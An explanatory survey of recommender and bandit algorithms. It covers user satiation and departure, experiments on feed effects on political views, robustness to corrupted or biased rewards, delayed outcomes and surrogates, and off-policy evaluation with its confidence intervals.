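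Boredom often passes, however. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) models this with a satiation level that rises each time an item is shown and fades while it is not. Suppose two songs each have a reward of 0.8 when fresh, every play adds 1 to a song's satiation, half of the satiation remains after each round, and each unit lowers the reward by 0.4. Repeating one song then gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and so on down to 0.4. Alternating between the two gives about 0.67 per play, so a system that plans ahead chooses variety.

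Dissatisfied users can also leave. Earlier bandit models treated departure as permanent, but *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) lets users return. Each piece of content produces revenue and changes the user's satisfaction, which determines the probability f of staying for the next round. A user who has left returns with probability (1 − c)f, where c is the friction of returning.

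Friction can give an app a reason to offer its users better content. Suppose better content keeps f at 0.9 instead of 0.8, and future revenue is discounted by 1% per round. If users return easily (c = 0), the better content raises the discounted number of visits from 80 to 90. If they never return (c = 1), the number rises from 4.8 to 9.2. If the better content reduced revenue per visit by 30%, the app would offer it only when users never return. Calvano and colleagues show that, when the app chooses content optimally, more friction can increase overall engagement, although it usually lowers revenue.

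When some users leave a site, the preferences of those who remain can look like a change in taste. If half of a site's visitors click on sensational headlines 20% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, the click rate for those headlines is 11%. Once the second half has left, the rate is 20%, although no one's tastes have changed. An operator who sees only click rates may conclude that users have come to like sensational headlines more.

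### Experiments with real users

Simulations assume how people respond to recommendations, so testing those assumptions requires experiments. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four, with 8,883 participants in total, on a site built to resemble YouTube. In the first three, participants started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from lists of recommendations. A slanted system offered three videos from the same side as the video just watched and one from the other side, while a balanced system offered two from each side. Surveys a week before and immediately afterwards measured each participant's policy views on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

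The slanted system raised the share of liberal videos that liberals watched by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives watched by 12 points. Opinions hardly moved, although the experiments were large enough to reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. The exceptions were in the third experiment, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. The fourth experiment compared fixed sequences of videos that became more extreme with sequences that didn't, and found no difference in opinions.

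These results are evidence against claims that a session of slanted recommendations radicalizes most viewers, but weaker evidence against a slow feedback loop. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average. In the model of Jiang and colleagues, five showings with δ = 0.01 change interest by at most 0.05, or the click probability by about one percentage point. That step size is assumed, not measured, but a self-reinforcing loop with steps this small could exist and still produce a null result over five videos. The recommendations also didn't adapt to a viewer's longer history. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects of long exposure or effects on small, susceptible groups.

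A longer experiment did find a change in opinions. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed, so the experiment could measure the effects of switching the algorithm both on and off. The table gives the changes in percentage points, compared with users who kept their original feed.

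| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

None of the changes in the last column is statistically significant. Across all questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the effect persists because users follow accounts that the algorithm shows them and keep following them after switching it off. This would help explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election found no political effects, since it only switched the algorithm off. However, the users who started on the chronological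 feed had chosen it over the default, so they may also have responded differently for other reasons.

Gauthier and colleagues found that users of X shifted on average in one direction, towards the content that the algorithm promoted, whereas in the degenerate loop model each user drifts further in the direction they already lean. They found no significant effect on party identification or on affective polarization, which is the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and towards the other. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests in its summary that political identities may take longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

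Some changes to a feed do affect how users feel about political opponents. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that Twitter users felt worse about the opposing political group after reading tweets selected for engagement than after reading tweets from a chronological feed. The survey asked about each tweet separately, so it can't show whether the feeling lasted. In a later experiment on X, researchers changed users' affective polarization by moving posts that expressed partisan animosity up or down in the feed. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert argues that this result helps reconcile the mixed evidence, because changing a feed's ideological mix often does little, while changing its hostility has a measurable effect. The expert also cautions that the experiment was run at the height of the 2024 election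 campaign and measured only short-term effects.

Lasting changes in behaviour may also come from what the recommender has learned about its users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomized experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. Users behaved differently during the campaign, and the recommender learned from that behaviour and changed which categories it showed them. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended, which the study describes as a backfire. The pattern of changes across categories and users pointed to the recommender's adaptation rather than persuasion or novelty alone.

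Higher engagement after a change to a feed is therefore poor evidence that users' tastes have changed, because it may result from what the recommender has learned about them. To test this, an operator could delete what the recommender learned during the campaign for a random group of users. If only that group's behaviour then returned to its earlier level, the lasting effect came from the recommender's records.

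## Rewards that are corrupted or measure the wrong thing

So far we have assumed that the recorded reward differs only by chance from the one the operator wants. On real sites, bots distort click rates, sellers write fake reviews, and a click is weak evidence that a visitor was glad to have read an article. The harm depends on whether these errors cancel out, stop, or recur in every round.

Random noise cancels out as more rewards are averaged. Corruption changes rewards by a total of at most C, the corruption budget, over all rounds. A systematic gap between a proxy reward and the goal recurs for as long as the policy runs. Suppose an action has a true mean reward of 0.5 and the policy averages n rewards of 0 or 1. The table gives the typical error from noise, the largest error from a corruption budget of 50, and the error from a systematic gap of 0.1.

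| Rewards averaged | Noise | Corruption | Systematic gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 | 0.1 |

More data corrects the errors caused by corrupted rewards, but only if the policy keeps trying the affected action. Confidence-bound rules rarely try actions that look bad, and an attacker can exploit this.

### Sixty-five false rewards in a million

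Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) introduced the corruption budget in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, using click fraud as an example. A bot repeatedly makes searches that bring up an advertisement but never clicks on it, so the advertisement's click rate looks low and its competitor gains.

Suppose two actions succeed with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and an attacker turns every success of the better action into a failure. The better action's observed average is then 0, so its UCB1 index is just the bonus √(2 ln t / n). UCB1 tries it only when this bonus exceeds the other action's index of just over 0.5, which happens about 108 times in the first million rounds. About 65 of those trials would have succeeded, so the attacker deprives the policy of about 100,000 successes by changing only about 65 rewards. Another nine million rounds require only about 12 more false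 rewards, because the bonus grows with the logarithm of time. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) cites a similar result for linear models with contexts, where an attacker can make the algorithm take a chosen action in nearly every round with total corruption that grows only logarithmically.

Rules that drop an action for good are even easier to mislead. Lykouris and colleagues point out that on the order of log T false rewards in the first rounds can make such a rule eliminate the best action. EXP3 can withstand these false rewards, but it can't take advantage of most rewards being genuine.

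If the operator knows C, a simple defence is to add C/n to the bonus of an action with n trials. In the example, 65 false rewards in 108 trials lower the average by 0.6, and 65/108 adds 0.6 back. The better action's index therefore stays above its true mean, and the policy keeps trying it. This defence adds regret of order C, even if nobody attacks.

For an unknown C, Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of an elimination rule side by side:

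1. In each round, the policy draws copy number ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). A million rounds call for about 20 copies.
2. The chosen copy picks an action and learns from its reward. With C = 1,000, copy 10 runs about once every 1,024 rounds, so it meets only about one unit of corruption on average.
3. When a slow copy drops an action, all the faster copies drop it too.

The fast copies find a good action quickly if the data are clean, and the slow copies correct them if the data are corrupted. Apart from logarithmic factors, the corruption term in the regret bound is of order KC/Δ for each worse action, where K is the number of actions and Δ is that action's gap to the best. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) reduced the sum of these terms to order KC.

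Some growth in regret with the amount of corruption, C, is unavoidable. Suppose two actions differ by 1 in mean reward, and an attacker makes them look identical for the first C rounds. The learner can only guess during those rounds, so it loses C/2 in reward on average.

### Giving less weight to unfamiliar cases

In a linear model, a false reward does the most damage when the policy has seen few similar cases. LinUCB's exploration bonus includes a measure of this unfamiliarity, √(xᵀA⁻¹x), where x is the feature vector and A summarizes past data. The same quantity limits how far a false reward of size 1 can move the fitted coefficients, relative to the width of their confidence interval.

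He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, use this to limit an attacker's influence. Their algorithm, CW-OFUL, works much like LinUCB but gives each observation the weight

w = min(1, α / √(xᵀA⁻¹x)).

A false reward of size c can then move the estimate by at most α|c|, so false rewards with total size C can move it by at most αC. With d features, choosing α = √d/C limits the combined shift to about √d, the same order as the error from noise.

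For d = 4 and C = 20, α is 0.1. If no earlier visitor had a certain feature, the first observation with it has an unfamiliarity of 1 and a weight of 0.1. A false reward of 1 then moves that feature's coefficient from 0 to 0.09, rather than to 0.5 without the weight. After a hundred observations with full weight, the unfamiliarity is about 0.1 and new observations count fully. CW-OFUL doesn't distinguish false rewards from genuine ones, so genuine rewards in unfamiliar cases also count for less at first.

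The regret bound is of order d√T + dC, ignoring logarithms. The table compares it with two other bounds for a million rounds, using d = 10 for the linear methods and K = 10 and log|F| = 10 for Qin and Zhang's method, where F is the class of reward functions.

| Method | Bound | C = 0 | C = 1,000 | C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW-OFUL | d√T + dC | 10,000 | 20,000 | 110,000 |
| LinUCB with a bonus widened in proportion to C | d√T + dC√T | 10,000 | No useful limit | No useful limit |
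| Qin and Zhang's method for general reward models | √(KT(C + log\|F\|)) | 10,000 | 100,000 | 316,000 |

Qin and Zhang count corrupted rounds, regardless of how large each change is, and their algorithm explores more when C is larger. The figures omit constants, so they show how quickly each guarantee weakens but not how much a site would lose.

*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) proves that every algorithm has worst-case regret of at least order dC. Suppose one of d unrelated actions gives a reward of 1, the others give 0, and an attacker replaces the good action's first C rewards with 0. The learner can't recognize the good action until it has tried it more than C times. All the actions look the same until then, so the search takes about dC/2 rounds on average.

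### Whether the attacker sees the choice first

An operator rarely knows the corruption budget C. He et al. suggest guessing √T, which is 1,000 for a million rounds. Regret then stays at order d√T if the true budget is smaller than the guess, but it can be linear if the budget is larger. They prove that no algorithm with low regret on clean data can avoid this weakness. If an algorithm's regret without corruption is at most R, it has linear regret on some problem with a corruption budget of order R/d.

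This result does not apply to the race between copies, because the attacker there must choose the false rewards before the policy draws an action. In the model of He et al., the attacker sees the action first, as a bot does when it reacts to the advertisement on its screen.

Whether the attacker acts before or after the draw matters even more for algorithms such as EXP3 that divide rewards by propensities. An attacker who sees the draw can wait until the policy picks an action with a propensity of 0.01, when each unit of corruption changes the reward estimate by 100. An attacker who must commit in advance would need to corrupt that action in about 100 rounds to affect one draw.

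*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) addresses the harder case for linear rewards that may also change arbitrarily from round to round. Its algorithm replaces the inverse propensity with a limit, set for each action, on how far one observation can move the estimates. For K actions, regret is of order √(dT log K) + dC, up to logarithms. The first term matches the best known rate without corruption, and the second matches the lower bound for the corruption term. The algorithm requires C as an input. For a continuous range of actions, it also needs a grid whose size grows exponentially with d, so that case still lacks an efficient method.

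Most of these guarantees also assume that extreme noise is rare. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) studies corruption together with heavy-tailed noise, which produces outliers even without corruption.

### The niche items that engagement misses

None of these methods helps if every recorded click is genuine but clicks are the wrong target. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, show how large the loss can be with a simple model. A platform shows two items per visit, and the user picks one or leaves. A popular item has the same mean value for everyone, set to 1 here. A niche item is worth (1 − p)/p to a fraction p of users, its fans, and −1 to the rest, so its average value is 0. Leaving also has a mean value of 0. Random variation changes each value from visit to visit, and the user takes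 the best option. If the items have mean values v₁ and v₂ for a user, then

chance of engagement = (e^v₁ + e^v₂) / (1 + e^v₁ + e^v₂), and

expected utility = ln(1 + e^v₁ + e^v₂).

With p = 0.01, a fan values the niche item at 99:

| Items on the page | User | Engagement | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two popular | Anyone | 84% | 1.86 |
| One popular, one niche | Not a fan | 76% | 1.41 |
| One popular, one niche | Fan | 100% | 99 |

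Engagement can't rise above 100%, so a delighted fan adds at most 16 percentage points, even though the fan's utility is more than 50 times as large. On a first visit, showing one niche item lowers average engagement by 8.7 points. If the platform discounts each future visit by 10%, finding the fans recovers at most 1.4 points later. A platform that maximizes engagement therefore never shows niche items and never learns who the fans are. Besbes and colleagues prove that never showing niche items maximizes engagement for any discount factor if fans are rare enough.

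They propose a policy called PEAR, which works as follows:

1. It shows each new user one popular and one niche item.
2. After each visit, it updates the probability that the user is a fan.
3. It keeps showing one of each as long as this probability is at least p, the share of fans in the population. Otherwise it shows two popular items.

Users who aren't fans pick the niche item only 9% of the time, so they see mixed pages for about 1.1 visits on average. Fans pick it almost every time and keep seeing it. PEAR doesn't need to measure utility, because it can identify fans from their repeated choices.

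The next table compares PEAR with always showing popular items, in the limit of very rare fans.

| Weight of each visit relative to the one before | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

For a very patient platform, PEAR comes close to the utility of a policy that is given every user's type from the start. Exploration loses little engagement because the page has two places, so the popular item stays available. If only one item fitted on the page, trying a niche item would lower engagement among users who aren't fans from 73% to 27%.

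The 54% gain depends heavily on how much fans value niche items. In the model, each fan values an item more when its fans are rarer, so fans add about 1 to average utility however few they are. If the one person in a hundred who is a fan valued the item at 10 instead of 99, the long-run gain would be only about 4%. Everyone else loses a little on the first visits and gains nothing.

PEAR also requires that the platform know p and the popular item's value, and that users' tastes stay the same. Besbes and colleagues relax the first requirement with DICE, which shows one item of each type for a fixed number of visits and then shows only the type the user chose more often. There are no field data, but in simulations with other distributions of niche value, DICE again gave up little engagement for a large gain in utility when the platform was patient and few users liked niche items.

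PEAR also assumes that users always choose what is best for them, so in its model engagement is a flawed reward only because it doesn't measure how much they like an item. PEAR would not help people who click on things they later regret.

### Asking users what they want

Field evidence suggests that what people engage with can differ from what they say they want, at least for political content. In the Twitter survey mentioned earlier, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues also compared the engagement algorithm's choices with users' stated preferences.

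The algorithm amplified tweets that expressed anger or hostility towards the other political side. Users did not prefer the political tweets that it selected for them, so engagement was a poor proxy for what they wanted from political content.

Milli and colleagues then ranked tweets by users' stated preferences instead. This reduced anger and hostility but risked strengthening echo chambers. Stated preferences are also a proxy, since people may give answers that sound respectable or may not know what will serve them well.

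Users can try to correct the proxy by refusing to engage. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who decides rationally whether to start an item but can't control how long they stay. Suppose someone wants calm music while working and listens to it for 10 minutes at a time, but listens to a favourite singer's distracting songs for 30. An algorithm that maximizes listening time will offer the singer's songs unless the user accepts them less than a third of the time. Each refusal means less enjoyment now and improves recommendations only later, so refusing is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. In Shirali's model, users need to plan much less far ahead if they can signal disinterest with even a small effort, such as an extra click on a button that has no other benefit.

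### Why ratings alone cannot reveal a shared bias

Operators can also ask outside raters to score each action, but some raters may be biased. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) argue in the preprint *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* that rules such as averaging the scores, taking the median, or trusting the raters who agree with most others cannot work in general. Their concern comes from training language models on human feedback, where a rater may be honest about arithmetic but favour the user's own opinion on politics.

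Suppose five raters score actions A and B in a disputed kind of context. The better action has a true reward of 0.6 and the other has 0.4. Their average scores fit two different situations:

| Rater | Score for A | Score for B | If A is better | If B is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Honest | Biased |
| 3 and 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Biased | Honest |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Indifferent | Indifferent |

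The argument then runs as follows:

1. The policy sees the scores but never the true rewards.
2. It has no other information about who is honest in these contexts.
3. Every rater gives the same scores, with the same noise, in both situations. The policy's data therefore follow the same distribution, however many rounds it runs and whichever actions it tries.
4. Any rule for combining scores must then choose A with the same probability q in both situations.
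5. The expected loss per disputed visit is 0.2(1 − q) if A is better and 0.2q if B is better. These add up to 0.2, so the loss is at least 0.1 in one of the two situations.

If a fifth of all visits are disputed, the policy loses at least 20,000 over a million visits in one of the situations, and the loss grows in proportion to traffic. Corruption budgets don't help here because the bias recurs in every disputed visit, which makes C proportional to T.

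The July 2026 version of the preprint uses a different construction, which doesn't work. In its second situation, the biased and honest raters give the same average scores, so a policy could tell the situations apart by checking whether the raters disagree. Swapping the roles, as in the table, fixes the argument.

The second premise is the one to question. If the operator knows that at least three of the five raters are honest in every context, neither situation in the table is possible, and the median score is reliable. Knowing that raters 1 and 2 have no stake in the outcome would also settle which scores to trust. But the raters' record on undisputed questions doesn't help, because all five may be accurate on those questions. The operator needs some information about the truth from outside the scores.

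### Learning when to trust each rater

Ghasemi and Crowley get this information from audits, which check a small random share of rounds and reveal whether the chosen action was good. The two situations above differ by 0.2 in the chance that an audit finds action A good, so telling them apart takes on the order of 1/0.2² = 25 audits of disputed visits. If the operator audits 5% of visits and 20% of visits are disputed, this takes about 2,500 visits, ignoring constant factors.

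Their algorithm, CESA-LinUCB, uses the audits to learn in which contexts each rater is reliable:

1. It predicts from the context how far to trust each rater, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. It chooses an action with LinUCB and collects all the raters' scores.
3. If an audit takes place, it checks which raters' scores matched the result and adjusts their trust models.
4. It updates its reward estimates, with each score weighted by the predicted trust in its rater.

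Trusting a biased rater does more harm than distrusting an honest one. It shifts the estimates permanently and can cause linear regret, whereas distrusting an honest rater only wastes data. If the policy keeps a quarter of the usable scores, for example, its uncertainty doubles. Ghasemi and Crowley therefore recommend a cautious threshold for trust.

The regret bound, up to logarithms, is

√(T · v / p_aud) + d√T + ε_tol · T.

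Here p_aud is the share of rounds that are audited, v measures how complex the boundary between reliable and unreliable contexts can be, and ε_tol is the bias the operator tolerates in a trusted rater. With a million rounds, 20 features, a linear boundary (v = 21), a tolerance of 0.01 and 5% of rounds audited, the three terms are about 20,500, 20,000 and 10,000. Cutting audits to 1% raises the first term to about 46,000. The last term grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so even a small tolerated bias eventually makes it larger than the other two.

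The bound assumes that the true boundary stays fixed over time and lies within the class of trust models. It also assumes that undetected bias affects the estimates, and that comparing a score with an audit identifies reliable raters more often than not. The last assumption is doubtful for a rater who praises everything. A policy that has learned well mostly chooses good actions, and this rater agrees with every audit of a good action, so the rater appears more trustworthy the longer the policy succeeds.

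Ghasemi and Crowley tested the algorithm on simulated data with five actions, 20 features and ten raters. Two raters were honest, three told the truth in half of the contexts and inverted the reward in the other half, and five gave every action a score of about 1. If an action's true reward is R, the average score in the contexts where the three liars invert it is

0.2R + 0.3(1 − R) + 0.5 = 0.8 − 0.1R,

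so the average ranks the actions backwards. In the other half of the contexts it is 0.5 + 0.5R, which ranks them correctly. The figure of 80% biased raters therefore describes the worse half of the contexts best.

CESA-LinUCB's total regret levelled off near 100, while LinUCB's regret grew linearly with averaged scores and was even higher with median scores. With audits in fewer than about 1% of rounds, CESA-LinUCB failed to learn which raters to trust. Its performance improved steeply as the audit rate rose to about 5%, then changed little. The experiment used fixed, artificial raters, so it doesn't show how many audits real ones would require. The preprint also describes a baseline that learns from audits alone, which would show how much the raters' scores add beyond the audits, but its text gives no result for that baseline.

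### Outcomes that arrive late

Sometimes the operator can measure the right outcome but has to wait for it. If a site with 1,000 visitors a day wants subscriptions that last 90 days, it makes 90,000 choices before the first result arrives.

Oh (2026), in *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays*, studies delay and corruption together for a policy that learns from comparisons between two options. Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret is of order d(√T + C + D), where D depends on the delays. If the delays are random and rarely far from their mean, D is that mean. If an adversary chooses them, D is the square root of their total. Over a million rounds with an average delay of 100 rounds, D is 100 in the random case and 10,000 in the adversarial one. The algorithm gives less weight to unfamiliar observations in the same way as CW-OFUL, and setting the weights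 requires estimates of both C and D.

Delay adds to regret without multiplying it, so a long-running site can tolerate it, but a 60-day campaign would end before any 90-day outcome arrived. Early results can also be misleading. Suppose one offer leads 10% of visitors to buy, all on the same day, and another leads 15% to buy, 5% on the same day and 10% later. A policy that counts every visitor who hasn't bought yet as a failure favours the worse offer at first. If it then stops showing the better offer, too few visitors will have seen that offer for their late purchases to correct the mistake quickly.

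The usual alternative is a surrogate, a short-term signal that stands in for the late outcome. A news site might use return visits within a week to predict subscriptions within a year. Suppose that in old data 10% of returning visitors subscribed, compared with 1% of the others, and the site now compares two styles of headline:

| Style | Visitors who return | Predicted subscriptions | Actual rate among those who return | Actual subscriptions |
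|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | 20% | 2.8% | 10% | 2.8% |
| Clickbait | 30% | 3.7% | 4% | 1.9% |

A policy that maximizes return visits picks the wrong style, even though return visits predict subscriptions under both styles. Clickbait brings people back but makes them less willing to pay, and return visits reflect only the first effect.

A correlation with the outcome is therefore not enough. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition in 1989, for clinical trials. Once the surrogate is known, the action must tell us nothing more about the outcome. In symbols, for an outcome Y, a surrogate S, an action a and a context x,

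P(Y | S, a, x) = P(Y | S, x).

The action must affect the outcome Y only through the surrogate S, and the relationship between S and Y must be the same now as in the old data. If both conditions hold, the average predicted outcome of each action equals its true mean, and the policy can rank actions without waiting to observe Y.

Using several short-term signals makes the condition more plausible, because together they can cover more of the ways an action affects the outcome. In the example, adding complaints and reading time to return visits might reveal the loss of trust. But a policy that searches among many actions tends to find those that raise the signals without raising the outcome, so a surrogate that worked for last year's headlines may fail for new ones.

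An operator can test the condition by assigning actions at random to a small group and waiting for the final outcomes. With 400 returning visitors for each style, the difference between subscription rates of 10% and 4% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so the test would clearly show the failure. But it takes a year and covers only the styles the site tried.

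## Estimating a policy's value from logged data

Randomized tests like the one for surrogates take time and give some people worse options, so operators prefer to learn from existing records. But the average rewards in a bandit policy's log tend to be too low for the actions it tried.

Suppose an action gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. A policy takes the action once, then takes it again only if the first reward was 1. Half the time, the log contains a single 0 and the average is 0. Otherwise, it contains a 1 followed by a 0 or another 1, and the average is 0.5 or 1. The expected average is 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.375, below the true mean of 0.5.

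Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that actions' logged averages are biased downwards under greedy, epsilon-greedy and UCB rules, and extend the result to Thompson sampling. The bias arises because the policy keeps choosing an action after a lucky start, so later results pull its average back towards the truth, but turns away after an unlucky start, which leaves the low average in the log. For example, if a greedy policy tries two actions with true means of 0.6 and 0.5 once each, then repeats the one with the higher result, choosing the better action in a tie, their formulas give expected averages of 0.54 and 0.45, so the bias is larger for the better action.

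More exploration reduces the bias. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026) calculate its size for UCB1 and similar rules in long experiments in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*. For two actions that each succeed half the time, their formula gives a bias of about 0.05 standard errors after a million rounds and 0.04 after a billion. That hardly affects a single confidence interval, but halving UCB1's exploration bonus would double the bias while cutting the regret from worse actions by about three-quarters.

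### Three ways to reweight a log

Off-policy evaluation estimates what one policy would earn from data that another policy collected. Let π(a | x) be the probability that the new policy picks action a in context x, and pₜ(aₜ | xₜ) the propensity in the log. Each of the n records gets the weight

wₜ = π(aₜ | xₜ) / pₜ(aₜ | xₜ).

The inverse propensity estimator averages the weighted rewards:

V_IPS = (1/n) Σₜ wₜ rₜ.

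Suppose a site shows action B with probability 0.1 in each of 1,000 rounds, and action A otherwise. B gets 20 clicks in 100 showings. The estimator for "always show B" weights each record of B by 1/0.1 = 10 and each record of A by 0. The estimated click rate is 10 × 20/1,000 = 0.2.

Each click on B counts ten times, so one extra click raises the estimate by 0.01 instead of 0.001. If B's true click rate is 0.2, the standard error is √(1.96/1,000), or about 0.044, and a rough 95% interval runs from 0.11 to 0.29. The standard error would be 0.013 if the site had shown B in all 1,000 rounds. With a propensity of 0.01, it would be 0.14.

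Some of this noise comes from how often the site happened to show B. If it had shown B 120 times and got 24 clicks, the estimate would be 0.24, although B's click rate is still 20%. The same formula would put the rate of visits without a click at 0.96, so the two rates would add up to 1.2. The self-normalized estimator avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights:

V_SN = Σₜ wₜ rₜ / Σₜ wₜ.

This gives 240/1,200 = 0.2. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) point out in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* that the self-normalized estimate always stays within the range of the observed rewards. It is slightly biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as the log grows.

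Keeping estimates within the range of possible rewards matters most when an operator searches a log for the best policy. In one example with 100 inputs and 100 possible outputs, the old policy chose at random. The right output earns 2 and any other earns 1. If no input occurs twice, a policy that repeats every logged output gets a weight of 100 on every record. The inverse propensity estimate of its reward is then at least 100, although no policy can earn more than 2. A search would pick this useless policy over the correct one. Operators can cap the weights, but in the example of action B, a cap of 5 would halve the estimate to 0.1.

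The doubly robust estimator adds a reward model, r̂(x, a), and uses the logged rewards to correct it:

V_DR = (1/n) Σₜ [ Σₐ π(a | xₜ) r̂(xₜ, a) + wₜ (rₜ − r̂(xₜ, aₜ)) ].

Without the correction, this is the direct method, which relies on the model alone. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) shows that the combined estimate is unbiased if either the model or the propensities are right. The analysis assumes that the model comes from separate data, such as another part of the log. The table applies the three formulas to the policy "always show B" with 20 clicks in 100 showings.

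| Model's click rate for B | Recorded propensity (true value 0.1) | Direct method | Inverse propensity | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.225 |

In the last row, the remaining error is the model's error of 0.05 multiplied by 1 − 0.1/0.2. Two moderate errors combine into a smaller one here, but the estimate is unreliable when both are large. A good model also lowers the standard error, here from 0.044 to 0.040. The standard error can't go much lower because the log contains only 100 showings of B.

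### Actions that the log doesn't cover

If the site had never shown B, the log would look the same whether B's click rate was 0 or 1, so no method could distinguish the two cases from the log. The inverse propensity estimate would still be 0, because every weight is 0, and the doubly robust estimate would be the model's prediction, made without any data on B. The self-normalized estimate would be 0/0, which at least makes the problem visible.

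Gaps are harder to notice when they affect only some contexts. Suppose half the visitors use phones, the site showed B only on desktop computers, and B's click rate there was 20%. The inverse propensity estimate for "always show B" is about 10%, since phone visits contribute nothing. The true click rate could be anywhere from 10% to 60%, depending on how often phone visitors would click B.

*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) shows that learning from logs that leave out some actions can fail badly. Its remedies include choosing only among actions that the old policy sometimes took, and limiting how far a new policy may stray from them. Both keep the estimates reliable but rule out any better action that the old policy never took. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) instead uses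 the log where it is informative and explores online only among the actions the log leaves out.

Deterministic policies such as UCB leave out some actions in every round. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) notes that existing estimators can't evaluate these actions or new ones. An analyst can still compute each action's average reward from a UCB log, and Wang and colleagues suggest using their formula to correct the bias in these averages.

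### Confidence intervals when the policy keeps learning

Inverse propensity weighting removes the bias in a bandit's averages, but it doesn't make the usual confidence intervals valid. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two equally good actions. The experiment assigns them at random in the first half, then assigns whichever looks better 90% of the time in the second half.

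In their example, each round adds variance to an action's estimate in proportion to 1/e, where e is the action's propensity in that round. Each later round adds about 1.1 if the action did well at first and 10 if it didn't. Over the whole experiment, the estimate is about twice as spread out in runs where the action started badly. Across all runs, the estimates therefore follow a mixture of a narrow and a wide distribution instead of a single bell curve, however long the experiment lasts. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side is based on a single bell curve.

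Their solution is to weight the doubly robust scores again before averaging them. In the simplest version, a round's extra weight is proportional to √e, where e is the propensity, so its contribution to the variance is e × 1/e = 1, whatever the policy did. A second version further reduces the weight of rarely chosen actions, which gives narrower intervals. The guarantee requires that propensities fall no faster than t^(−α) for some α below 1. This rules out algorithms that drop an action for good, but still allows sublinear regret.

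In simulations with three actions and up to 100,000 rounds, these intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. Ordinary intervals around sample averages failed to contain it far too often when the actions were equally good or nearly so. Sample averages often had the smaller typical error when the actions differed greatly in value, so the most accurate estimate and the most reliable interval may come from different methods.

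*Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021) extends this kind of correction to policies that use contexts. In experiments on 57 datasets, its confidence intervals had the right coverage where those from earlier methods did not.

These intervals are valid only at a sample size the analyst fixes in advance. An operator who checks a 95% interval every day and stops at the first good result will be wrong more than 5% of the time. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value, so the operator can stop whenever they like. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, construct such sequences from inverse propensity and doubly robust scores. A site using one could switch to another policy as soon as the data clearly favour it.

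The width of their intervals depends on how much the weighted rewards actually vary. Suppose a trial gives a new treatment to most patients with probability 1/5, but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1,000. The weights are 5 for most treated patients and 1,000 for a few, so an interval based on the largest possible weight would be needlessly wide. The method works even while the logging policy keeps learning. However, it needs known, non-zero propensities for every action the new policy might take, so it can't be used with UCB logs.

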